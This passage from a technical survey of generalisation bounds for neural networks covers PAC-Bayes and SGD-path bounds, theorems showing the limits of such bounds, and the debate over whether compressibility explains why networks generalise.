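and the expected value of the bracket is exactly the penalty. The information cost bounds the gap after the shift. Since that cost nearly vanished in the experiments, the penalty made up almost the whole bound, and the penalty was then close to the gap itself. Peng and colleagues estimated it using gradients on validation examples. With the same examples, we could measure the gap directly. They name this dependence as the bound's main limitation and accept that it rules out self-certified learning.

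The estimates also rely on a second-order approximation of the change in loss. When Peng and colleagues computed the older bounds with curvature estimates from validation data, the best noise level gave a "bound" of minus infinity, probably because the approximation was no longer accurate. The new bound needs far less noise, so the approximation should be more accurate. The experiments capped the cross-entropy loss at about 27.6 nats and trained six networks per setting, each on only a sixth of the training images.

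### Using the random initial weights

SGD has one source of continuous randomness, its initial weights. In *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022) use this randomness to prove a high-probability bound for the network that training returns, with no added noise. The prior is the distribution of the initial weights, and the posterior is the distribution of the final weights after training on $S$ from a random draw of the initial weights. A disintegrated bound needs the posterior density at the final weights, and Clerico and colleagues show how to calculate it from the training path.

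Take one weight and full-batch gradient descent on a training loss with second derivative $h$. One step moves $w$ to $w-\eta\tilde R'(w)$, so two nearby starting points end up closer together by a factor of $1-\eta h$. The probability between them stays the same, and the density therefore rises by a factor of $1/(1-\eta h)$. With many weights, each eigenvalue $h_{t,i}$ of the Hessian at step $t$ contributes such a factor. If $p_0$ is the density of the initial weights, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and initialisation,

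$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R(w_T)\,\|\,R(w_T)\right)\le\frac1n\left(\ln\frac{p_0(w_0)}{p_0(w_T)}+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_i\ln\frac{1}{1-\eta h_{t,i}}+\ln\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta}+\frac\delta2\right).$$

A flat direction adds nothing to the KL divergence. With a step size of 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.105 nats per step, or 105 nats after 1,000 steps. This contribution keeps growing after training has converged, because the posterior contracts towards individual minima. For Gaussian initial weights, the first term is the increase in the sum of squared weights divided by twice the initial variance. In a network the size of the 600-unit one, a 1% increase in that sum would add about 2,400 nats.

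The density calculation works only if no two starting points lead to the same weights. To ensure this, Clerico and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the curvature along the path is at most $M$ in magnitude, and that the step size is at most $1/(2M)$. On a quadratic loss with curvature $M$, gradient descent converges for any step size below $2/M$, so the theorem covers a quarter of that range. The training loss must also be twice differentiable, and the number of steps must be fixed in advance. A union bound allows a choice among $k$ possible stopping times and adds only $\ln k$.

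The result extends to SGD, with the Hessian of each minibatch's loss replacing that of the full loss. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, loosens the bound much more. With a momentum of 0.9, every step shrinks volumes in the combined space of weights and velocities by a factor of 0.9 per weight. Under Clerico and colleagues' general theorem, this adds a penalty of 0.105 nats per weight, or about 49,600 nats a step for the MNIST network. (Their formula for momentum has a minus sign in front of this term, apparently a misprint.) The bound would be vacuous within about twenty steps. They left numerical tests on networks to future work.

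### Conditions and computed values

| Bound | Type of guarantee | Source of randomness | Step size | Smoothness | Computed for a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negrea and colleagues | Expected gap | Gaussian noise in training | Any schedule fixed in advance | None | Yes, a small network on MNIST |
| Neu and colleagues | Expected gap | Gaussian noise in the proof | Any schedule fixed in advance | Differentiable; bounded curvature for the rates | Only later, by Peng and colleagues, in a related form |
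| Peng and colleagues | Expected gap | Gaussian noise in the proof, after a shift | No limit | Three continuous derivatives and a bounded remainder | Yes, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with validation data |
| Clerico and colleagues | High probability | Initial weights | At most $1/(2M)$ | Two derivatives, curvature at most $M$ along the path | No |

ResNet-18 has ReLU units, so it doesn't strictly meet the smoothness condition in its own row.

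Algorithmic stability also follows the path of SGD, but it compares two runs whose training sets differ in one example. When the loss isn't convex, each step can multiply the distance between the runs by $1+M\eta$. With $M=1$ and a constant step size of 0.1, the distance can grow by a factor of about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 steps. With a step size of $0.1/t$ at step $t$, the factor is only about 2, so stability bounds for neural networks usually assume steps that shrink like $1/t$, although training at that rate is very slow. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement to $1/\sqrt t$ for certain networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output. They measure the loss after rescaling the weights to length 1, and on that scale the steps still shrink like $1/t$.

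## What PAC-Bayes bounds provably cannot show

Many of the bounds in the previous sections are vacuous for ordinary networks. A more careful proof might tighten some of them, but researchers have proved that several kinds of bound cannot be tightened. Some of these theorems concern one algorithm on one data distribution. Others cover every algorithm but use a different distribution for each, so they are less informative about SGD on any particular dataset.

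### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should lower both the test error and any bound that explains it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this by training fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They used SGD with a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Two norm-based bounds, including the PAC-Bayes margin bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, using sixteen times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6.

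Both bounds divide a product of norms by $\sqrt n$, but that product grew faster than $\sqrt n$. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Moving the centre of the prior would not solve the problem, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two separate datasets also ended up further apart as $n$ increased, so no single centre can be close to all of them. The distance from initialisation also grew when the networks were trained with squared loss, which doesn't push the weights towards infinity as cross-entropy does. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

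### A classifier that fails when the noise changes sign

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, and they prove that it can fail with a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. A few signal coordinates $x_1$ equal $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The other $D$ coordinates, $x_2$, contain Gaussian noise of variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. Starting from zero, training with a step size of 1 gives

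$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the prediction is correct. The signal contributes exactly 4 to this product on every input. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, this standard deviation is about 1, and the error rate is about 0.004%. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length of about 32, so the total is about 36.

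Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal and the labels unchanged, gives a new dataset $S'$. The output drops to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every example in $S'$ wrong. Yet $S'$ is just as likely to be drawn as the original dataset $S$, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound is a number $\epsilon$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, $|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le\epsilon$ for every $h$ in a class. To make $\epsilon$ as small as possible, we can shrink the class to the classifiers that the algorithm actually produces. We can also ignore a fraction $\delta$ of datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every classifier. A random dataset $S$ and its reversed version $S'$ have the same distribution, so we ignore each with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta\le1/4$, we therefore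 keep some pair $S$ and $S'$ for which the classifier trained on $S$ has almost no true risk but an error of 100% on $S'$. Hence $\epsilon$ must be almost 1, and even the tightest two-sided bound is nearly vacuous for a classifier that generalises almost perfectly.

The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far true risk can be above or below empirical risk. Every classifier in the reduced class has a true risk near zero, so its true risk can't be far above its empirical risk on any dataset. Uniform convergence fails only because empirical risk can be much higher than true risk, which an upper bound on true risk doesn't need to rule out. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not cover a purely one-sided bound, but they point out that existing techniques control both directions.

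### A ReLU network and two spheres

The linear example has coordinates that contain only noise. To show that the effect doesn't depend on them, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two classes in 1,000 dimensions, one distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the training set size $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$.

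They then moved each training point straight onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. This new dataset has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even when it contained about 60,000 points. Plots show that the decision boundary bends around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other class. Around random test points, the boundary usually runs between the spheres. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier, except that the misclassification is shown by experiment and not proved for SGD. They give a full proof for a network of infinite width with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer.

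They conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale, with many tiny fluctuations near the training points. These fluctuations hardly affect the true risk, but they make uniform convergence fail.

### Derandomised bounds and the replies

The binary KL bound is also two-sided, since it is small only if the average training error and the average true risk are close. Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their result to two ways of derandomising a PAC-Bayes bound: adding the change in risk caused by the noise, and using margins. If the linear classifier's true risk is at most $\epsilon$, no bound of the first kind on its generalisation gap can be smaller than

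$$e^{-3/2}(1-\epsilon)-(1-e^{-3/2})\,\epsilon.$$

For $\epsilon=1\%$ this is 21 percentage points. Such a bound would not be vacuous, but it would never shrink, however much data we had.

This extension requires a single number that covers every classifier in the class on every typical dataset, including the classifier trained on $S$ when we evaluate it on $S'$. In practice we only need a bound for a classifier on its own training set. Suppose we set the noise weights $w_2$ to zero. The simplified classifier makes no errors, and the original agrees with it on all the training data and on all but 0.004% of new inputs. A bound for the simplified classifier plus a limit on this disagreement would be tight for the original too. *Bound to Disagree* uses this method, but needs fresh inputs to measure the disagreement. Nagarajan and Kolter agree that the simplified classifier has a good bound, but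 reply that this bound doesn't fully explain why the original generalises, and that uniform convergence can't extend it to the original.

For a randomised classifier, the result depends on where we centre the posterior. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the learned $w_2$, and use a prior with the same variance centred at zero. The KL divergence is then about $16n/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=1$ this is 16 nats per training example, far too large for a useful bound. At $\sigma=10$ it is only 0.16 nats per example, but the added noise raises the average true risk to about 47%. No value of $\sigma$ brings the binary KL bound below 50%.

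If we centre the posterior at $w_2=0$ instead, the noise coordinates add nothing to the divergence. With ten signal coordinates, 10,000 training examples and suitable variances, the divergence is about 5.5 nats. The randomised classifier then has an error rate of about 0.03%, and the bound is about 0.2%. The PAC-Bayes theorem can therefore certify a good classifier in this example, but not one centred on the learned weights. Dziugaite and Roy also had to move the means of their posterior away from the SGD solution to get tight bounds on MNIST.

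Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this kind of reply into a general method. Like the derandomisation method of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, it splits the expected generalisation gap into the gap of a surrogate predictor and two differences between the original predictor and the surrogate, one in true risk and one in training error. The surrogate may be any predictor, random or fixed, rather than only a noisy copy of the original, and it may depend on the training data. The method needs uniform convergence only for the surrogate's gap, and only over a class that contains the surrogates. The two differences require separate arguments.

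The main example is linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. The learner picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the training loss is zero while the true risk is at least $\sigma^2$. Under a condition on the inputs that Bartlett and colleagues call "benign", the true risk approaches $\sigma^2$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows. But for any class that contains the learned vector with probability above 2/3, no uniform convergence bound on the gap between true risk and training loss can stay at or below $1.5\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows.

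For the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues use the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under the benign condition, and both differences can be calculated directly. The surrogate's training loss, for example, exceeds the learner's by exactly the average squared noise. Negrea and colleagues also study a variant of Nagarajan and Kolter's example, in which discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to restore uniform convergence. Nobody can remove the noise from real labels, so the regression surrogate is useful in proofs but doesn't give a computable bound.

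### Thresholds on a line

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is about particular algorithms, but *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves a result about every learning algorithm, on one of the easiest tasks in learning theory. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to $N$. Numbers up to an unknown threshold $k$ are labelled $-1$, and larger numbers are labelled $+1$. Any algorithm that picks a threshold consistent with its training data will learn this task. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large $N$ is.

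Now fix the number of examples $n$ and any algorithm that returns a posterior $Q$. For any number $K$, however large, there are a domain size $N$ and a distribution over labelled numbers such that, whatever prior $P$ we choose, with probability at least 1/16 over the training set,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)>K\quad\text{or}\quad\mathbb{E}_QR>\tfrac14.$$

No algorithm can learn thresholds and also have a useful PAC-Bayes bound for every distribution, even if we choose the prior with full knowledge of the distribution.

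The large divergence arises even for a simple learner that puts the threshold at the largest training example labelled $-1$. If the inputs are uniform and the true threshold is in the middle, this example could be any of roughly $N/n$ numbers, so the divergence from any prior is typically about $\ln(N/n)$. For 64-bit whole numbers and 50 examples, that is about 40 nats, or 0.8 nats per example, and the bound on the error rate is above 50%.

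The learner could round its threshold to one of 20 evenly spaced positions, which would limit the divergence to $\ln20\approx3$ nats. This works for the uniform distribution, but if all the inputs lie between two neighbouring positions, the learner can't separate them. Someone who knows the input distribution can always pick good positions, so no single distribution is hard for all algorithms. Livni and Moran therefore have to construct a hard distribution for each algorithm.

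The proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside any sufficiently large structure. For every algorithm, there is a large set of numbers on which its prediction at a new point depends almost entirely on the order of the training examples, their labels, and how many of them lie below the point. If the algorithm learns the threshold, its average prediction must jump somewhere, and it can only jump at a training example. The posterior therefore determines where that example lies. Since the example could be almost anywhere in the set, most of the possible posteriors are far from any given prior.

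The proof needs extremely large domains, because the size of the regular set depends on the logarithm of $N$ taken $n$ times. With only two training examples and an accuracy parameter $\gamma$ of 1/4, the guaranteed size exceeds 1 only if $\ln\ln N$ is above 260 billion. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on the domain perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The result leaves open whether thresholds have vanishing PAC-Bayes bounds if the number of examples grows like $\log^*N$, the number of logarithms needed to reduce $N$ to 1 or less. For 64-bit numbers and base-2 logarithms, $\log^*N$ is 5.

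According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper uses a loose version of the PAC-Bayes bound and that one-dimensional classification has little practical interest. Livni and Moran responded to the first objection by saying that even Seeger's bound can fail. This is expected because any bound that increases with the KL divergence becomes vacuous when the divergence is arbitrarily large. They responded to the second by saying that the result holds for any class that contains one-dimensional classifiers, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

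*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states the scope more exactly, in terms of the Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner that predicts labels one at a time, when some member of the class fits all the labels. For thresholds it grows like $\log N$, because the adversary can use binary search. Every class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily large sets of thresholds, so Livni and Moran's theorem applies to it.

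### Priors that see an unordered double sample

Grünwald and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the prior depend on the $n$ pairs that define conditional mutual information. Each pair consists of a training example and a partner from a second sample, and the prior may not depend on which of the two is in the training set. Olivier Catoni and Jean-Yves Audibert had already used priors of this kind in the 2000s.

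Thresholds can label $2n$ given points in at most $2n+1$ ways, however large the domain. If the prior is uniform over a set containing one threshold for each labelling, a learner that always returns a threshold from this set has a divergence of at most $\ln(2n+1)$, which is 4.6 nats for 50 examples. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Grünwald and colleagues show that some algorithm that minimises the training error has a divergence of at most $d\ln(2n)$. PAC-Bayes bounds with such priors therefore recover the classical rates for VC classes, and we can calculate this limit on the divergence without collecting the second sample.

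The reply is less helpful for neural networks. The limit $d\ln(2n)$ is useless when $d$ exceeds the number of training examples, as it does for the 600-unit MNIST network. The bound is also vacuous if the trained weights reveal which member of each pair was in the training set, as are bounds based on conditional mutual information.

### Convex problems that gradient descent can learn

Some generalisation bounds are too loose even on problems that are easy for gradient descent. In the usual setting of stochastic convex optimisation, the loss changes at a bounded rate and the weights stay within a ball of fixed size. With suitable settings and $n$ training examples, gradient descent then comes within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible risk, whatever the number of weights, as can be proved using algorithmic stability. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient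 Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves that several bounds based on mutual information or KL divergence can't give the same guarantee.

One of their examples takes only a few lines. Each training example $z$ is a vector of $2n^2$ coordinates with a single 1 in a random place and zeros elsewhere. The loss is $-w\cdot z$, and the weights have length at most 1. If the training examples all differ, $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$ lead to

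$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i.$$

The training loss is $-1/\sqrt n$ and the expected loss on a new example is almost zero, so the generalisation gap is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. But the non-zero weights are a list of the training examples. If we draw $n$ pairs of examples and train on one from each, all $2n$ examples differ with a probability of about 37%, and we can then tell from the weights which member of each pair we used. The conditional mutual information is therefore at least about $0.25n$ nats. Dividing by $n$ leaves a constant, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

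Added noise might hide this information, as in the noisy copies of SGD in the previous section. Haghifam and colleagues rule out Gaussian noise on the final weights as a remedy with a second example, in which each $z$ consists of about $1.5\,n^22^n$ coin flips. For $n=20$ that is 629 million coordinates, of which about 600 will be zero in every training example. Gradient descent leaves the weights of those coordinates 0.005 from zero and the others much closer. The trained weights therefore reveal which coordinates were always zero, which is almost always enough to identify the training set.

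To hide these weights, the noise would need a standard deviation of around 0.005. But the true risk includes half the squared length of the weight vector, which grows when noise is added to 629 million weights. Keeping the increase in squared length below 1 requires a standard deviation below 0.00004, less than a hundredth of what is needed to hide the weights. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, every noise level gives either a large information term or a large change in the loss.

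The same happens, with at least constant probability over the training set, to the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with the oracle prior and to the conditional version of Grünwald and colleagues. Priors that depend on an unordered double sample fix the problem for thresholds, but they don't help here. The oracle prior minimises the divergence only on average, and Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether another prior could give a better high-probability bound. They also leave open how Gaussian noise affects the bounds when the loss is smooth or strongly convex, and whether noise adapted to the problem would work. The theorem doesn't cover the data-dependent shift of Peng and colleagues, for example.

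Livni shows that the difficulty is not specific to gradient descent. The loss in Livni's example is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, where each of the $d$ coordinates of $z$ is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with an unknown bias. The mean of $z$ minimises the expected loss, and the average of the $n$ training examples has an expected loss at most $1/n$ above that minimum, whatever $d$ is.

With 1,000 training examples, a million weights and unbiased coordinates, each coordinate of the average contains about 4.2 nats of information about the data, or 4.2 million nats in total. The mutual-information bound on the generalisation gap is then about 183, although the loss can't exceed 4 and the actual gap is 0.002.

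Using a learner whose output reveals less about the training data would not solve the problem, because any accurate estimate of the biases must be correlated with the data in many coordinates at once. Livni proves this with a lemma from research on privacy. A learner that comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest risk must, on some distribution, have mutual information of at least order $d/(\epsilon^5n^6)$, ignoring logarithms. At a fixed accuracy, this makes the mutual-information bound vacuous only when $d$ is above roughly $n^7$, far more weights than any real network has. A stronger result holds for learners that nearly minimise the training loss. Their best possible mutual-information bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, no better than a bound based on counting weights.

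A standard uniform convergence argument limits the generalisation gap on this problem to order $1/\sqrt n$ for all weight vectors at once, with no dependence on $d$, even though the information-theoretic bound fails. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, uniform convergence itself fails, although the classifier is just as easy to learn.

### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures on convolutional networks and found that some failed in surprising ways. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), examined 24 measures under many controlled changes to training. Most correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one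 setting.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound in a large family can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. If a class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, no number computed from the training set and the learned predictor can always be within about 12.5 percentage points of the true risk. Any such estimate fails to come that close for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, so the result does not depend on a few contrived cases.

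Take $d$ points that the class shatters, give them random labels, and draw $d/2$ training examples from them uniformly. The sample misses about 61% of the points. Suppose the algorithm returns a predictor that fits the sample. Its true risk is zero if, by luck or good design, it also matches the labels of all the missed points, and about 30% if it guesses those labels at random. The training set and predictor have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any estimate of the true risk based only on them must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of the cases.

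The theorem should easily apply to the 600-unit MNIST network, because the network has more than eight times as many parameters as training images. A PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior is also a number of this kind once we have a rule for choosing the posterior. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers PAC-Bayes bounds based on flatness, norm-based bounds and some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that other researchers disagree about which bounds it covers.

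These bounds are all still valid, and the theorem allows them to be tight on some datasets. A prior that suits natural images can give a good bound on them, as long as the bound is loose elsewhere. The theorem's limit does not apply to test-set bounds, because they use extra data.

Knowing the algorithm helps in some cases. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same predictor, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound can be tight on every distribution for an algorithm that learns a rich enough set of functions. Their main example is the parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even.

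Suppose the inputs have 20 bits, there are ten training examples, and the algorithm prefers parities that use only the first ten bits. If the first ten bits of the examples are linearly independent (in arithmetic modulo 2), exactly one such parity fits the data, whatever the labels are, and the algorithm returns it. Another 1,023 parities also fit the data, and each disagrees with the returned one on exactly half of all inputs. The true risk is therefore 0 if the returned parity is the correct one and 50% if another is, and which case holds cannot be determined from the data and the algorithm. Any estimate of the risk must be wrong by at least 25 points in one case. With 11 labels instead of two, the corresponding functions disagree on ten-elevenths of inputs, and the unavoidable error rises to about 45 points.

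Some specially designed networks provably learn a suitable set of parities with SGD, so the theorem applies to certain neural networks. A tight bound for such an algorithm requires an assumption about the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds specific to both an algorithm and a family of distributions.

### What each theorem fixes

None of these theorems proves that every bound must be loose for a standard network trained by ordinary SGD on a real dataset. They therefore don't conflict with Dziugaite and Roy's nonvacuous bounds on MNIST, or with the tighter ones that came later. The table shows what each result holds fixed and which methods it doesn't apply to.

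| Result | Algorithm | Distribution | Prior | Form of bound | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Gradient descent on specific models | One, constructed in advance | Any, even one that depends on the distribution | Two-sided uniform convergence, including two kinds of derandomised PAC-Bayes | Bounds for a simplified or random classifier |
| Livni and Moran | Any | Chosen to defeat the algorithm | Any, even one that depends on the distribution | Any that grows with the KL divergence | Priors that see an unordered double sample |
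| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, with or without Gaussian noise at the end | One for each sample size | The oracle prior, ordinary or conditional | Mutual information and PAC-Bayes | Algorithmic stability |
| Livni | Any accurate learner | Chosen to defeat the algorithm | The oracle prior, which is the best on average | Mutual information | Uniform convergence, for the loss in the proof |
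| Gastpar and colleagues, algorithm unknown | Almost half of all combinations with a distribution | Almost half of all combinations with an algorithm | Fixed without knowledge of either | Any function of the training set and the predictor | Test-set bounds, or assumptions about the algorithm or distribution |
| Gastpar and colleagues, algorithm known | Any that learns a rich enough set of functions | At least one that the class can fit | May depend on the algorithm but not on the distribution | Any function of the training set and the algorithm | Test-set bounds, or assumptions about the distribution |

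## Does a tight bound explain why networks generalise?

None of the theorems in the previous section rules out a tight bound for a network trained by SGD on real data, and the best PAC-Bayes bounds are already within a few percentage points of the test error. Such a bound certifies that a network generalises, but it need not explain why. For example, a test-set bound is usually even tighter, but it does not explain why the network succeeds on the test images. To explain generalisation, we would have to derive the low true risk from facts about the data, the architecture or the training that we can establish without first measuring how well the network generalises.

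### Five tests for an explanatory bound

Nagarajan and Kolter list five conditions that they consider necessary for a bound to explain generalisation:

- It should be small, ideally nonvacuous.
- It should depend on width and depth in the same way as the generalisation gap, for example by falling as networks get wider.
- It should hold for the network that SGD returned, with no added noise, compression or explicit regularisation.
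- It should rise with the proportion of randomly changed labels.
- It should shrink with more training data, at the same rate as the gap.

In 2019 they knew of no bound that met even the first four conditions together. The table shows which conditions each bound from the earlier sections meets.

| Type of bound | Small | Follows width and depth | Holds for SGD's network | Larger with random labels | Shrinks with more data |
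|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norms and margins | No | No | Yes | Usually | Not with small batches |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on random weights | Nonvacuous on MNIST | No | Only for a noisy version | Yes | Unclear |
| PAC-Bayes, prior learned from data | Yes | Yes, on CIFAR-10 | Only for a noisy version | Yes | Probably |
| Compression | Often nonvacuous | Mixed results | Only for a compressed version | Yes | If the description grows slowly |
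| Path of SGD | Only with added noise or validation data | Unclear | Some do | Yes, in one study | Under smoothness conditions |
| Test set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test-set bound passes every test and explains nothing, so the five conditions are not sufficient.

The random-label test also can't help us choose between two nonvacuous bounds, although it does rule out VC dimension. If all the labels are random, every predictor has the same true risk as guessing, and a valid bound cannot be lower than that. Any valid bound that is informative for the true labels therefore passes the test.

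### Ranking networks by complexity

The two large studies of complexity measures mentioned earlier tested whether the measures follow changes in training and architecture. Jiang and colleagues (2019) checked how well each measure ranked their networks by generalisation gap. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The two measures that combine sharpness with weight norm had correlations of 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ranked about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

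An average like this can hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found such failures for every measure it examined. Researchers from both studies then helped run a competition on predicting generalisation at NeurIPS 2020.

Ranking networks by their generalisation gap is in one way easier than bounding the gap, because multiplying a measure by a million doesn't change the order. A vacuous bound can therefore rank networks well. But a measure may also rank networks well because it shares a cause with the gap. If small batches reduce both, for example, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

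Newer work has found other predictors, such as the separate measures of sharpness and complexity that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2026. Hodgkinson and colleagues cite evidence that the eigenvalues of weight matrices are unusually strong indicators of a model's quality. In well-trained networks the large eigenvalues tend to follow a power law, and one can estimate its exponent without any training or test data. The exponent is useful for diagnosing a model whose data are secret, but it can't give a guarantee because it depends only on the weights, and the same weights can have a low risk on one data distribution and a high risk on another.

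### The case that compressibility is the explanation

Lotfi and colleagues titled their 2022 paper "PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization". They base this claim on how the bounds change with the data and the model. For example, shuffling the pixels loosened the bounds, and building rotational symmetry into a network tightened them on rotated images.

Wilson (2025) extends this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and argues more generally that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already account for the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling. The key idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A model with such a bias can represent almost anything but uses its flexibility only when fitting the data requires it.

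Wilson's main example is a polynomial of very high order, fitted with the penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

on its coefficients $w_j$. With $\gamma=2$, a coefficient of 1 on $x$ adds 2 to the penalty, and the same coefficient on $x^{15}$ adds 32,768. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line. If they are pure noise, a polynomial of order 150 can still pass through every point. The model can therefore memorise noise and yet generalise from structured data, just like the networks in the random-label experiment.

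For neural networks, Wilson measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the trained network. Nobody can compute this length, but the size of a compressed file is an upper limit on it. A compression bound guarantees that a network that makes few training errors and compresses to a small file has low true risk. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which such enormous models are simple. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure.

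Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and do not need SGD, show the same pattern. Wilson reports that a Gaussian process fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with some labels altered, and that its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior gives to the training labels, also fell. For the negative log loss with $\lambda=n$, the marginal likelihood is the term $\mathbb{E}_Pe^{-\lambda\hat R}$ in the minimum of Catoni's bound, so a lower marginal likelihood corresponds to a worse bound.

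The position also requires an account of why adding parameters helps. Wilson argues that larger networks have a stronger preference for simple solutions, and supports this with the effective dimension of the loss around a solution,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\alpha},$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and $\alpha$ is a constant. A sharp direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0. If we set $\alpha=1/(\lambda\sigma_0^2)$, each term is exactly the fraction of its prior variance that a direction loses in the best Gaussian posterior for Catoni's bound, by the formula derived in the section on flat minima. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the effective dimension rose with width until the network could fit all its training data. It then fell as the network grew wider still, and from that point it moved with the test loss.

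The evidence from the bounds is less consistent. Wilson states that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, and that recent bounds become tighter as models grow. But Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds for images were tighter for networks with fewer parameters, and the largest of the LLaMA2 models had the worst bound. Finzi and colleagues' estimate of the information in the Pythia models also grew with model size, though more slowly than the number of parameters.

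Wilson also cites an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 to show how tight these bounds can be. Lotfi and colleagues obtained that figure with a prior learned from part of the data. Without data in the prior, their bound was 58.2%. The 16.6% bound gives a stronger guarantee, but it is weaker evidence for Wilson's explanation than the 58.2% bound, because using a learned prior assumes good generalisation.

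Compression bounds explain why a network with few training errors and a short enough description must generalise, but not why SGD finds such networks when it trains on photographs. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models tend towards simple solutions, and suggests that flat, compressible solutions take up a larger share of weight space in larger networks.

### What the prior has to contain

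Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that PAC-Bayes contributes little to the explanation, because the prior does almost all the work. For a fixed $\lambda$, the lowest value of Catoni's bound over all posteriors is

$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_Pe^{-\lambda\hat R}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The data and the network affect this expression only through the distribution of the empirical risk over predictors drawn from the prior. Two architectures with the same distribution therefore have the same best bound, even if one generalises far better.

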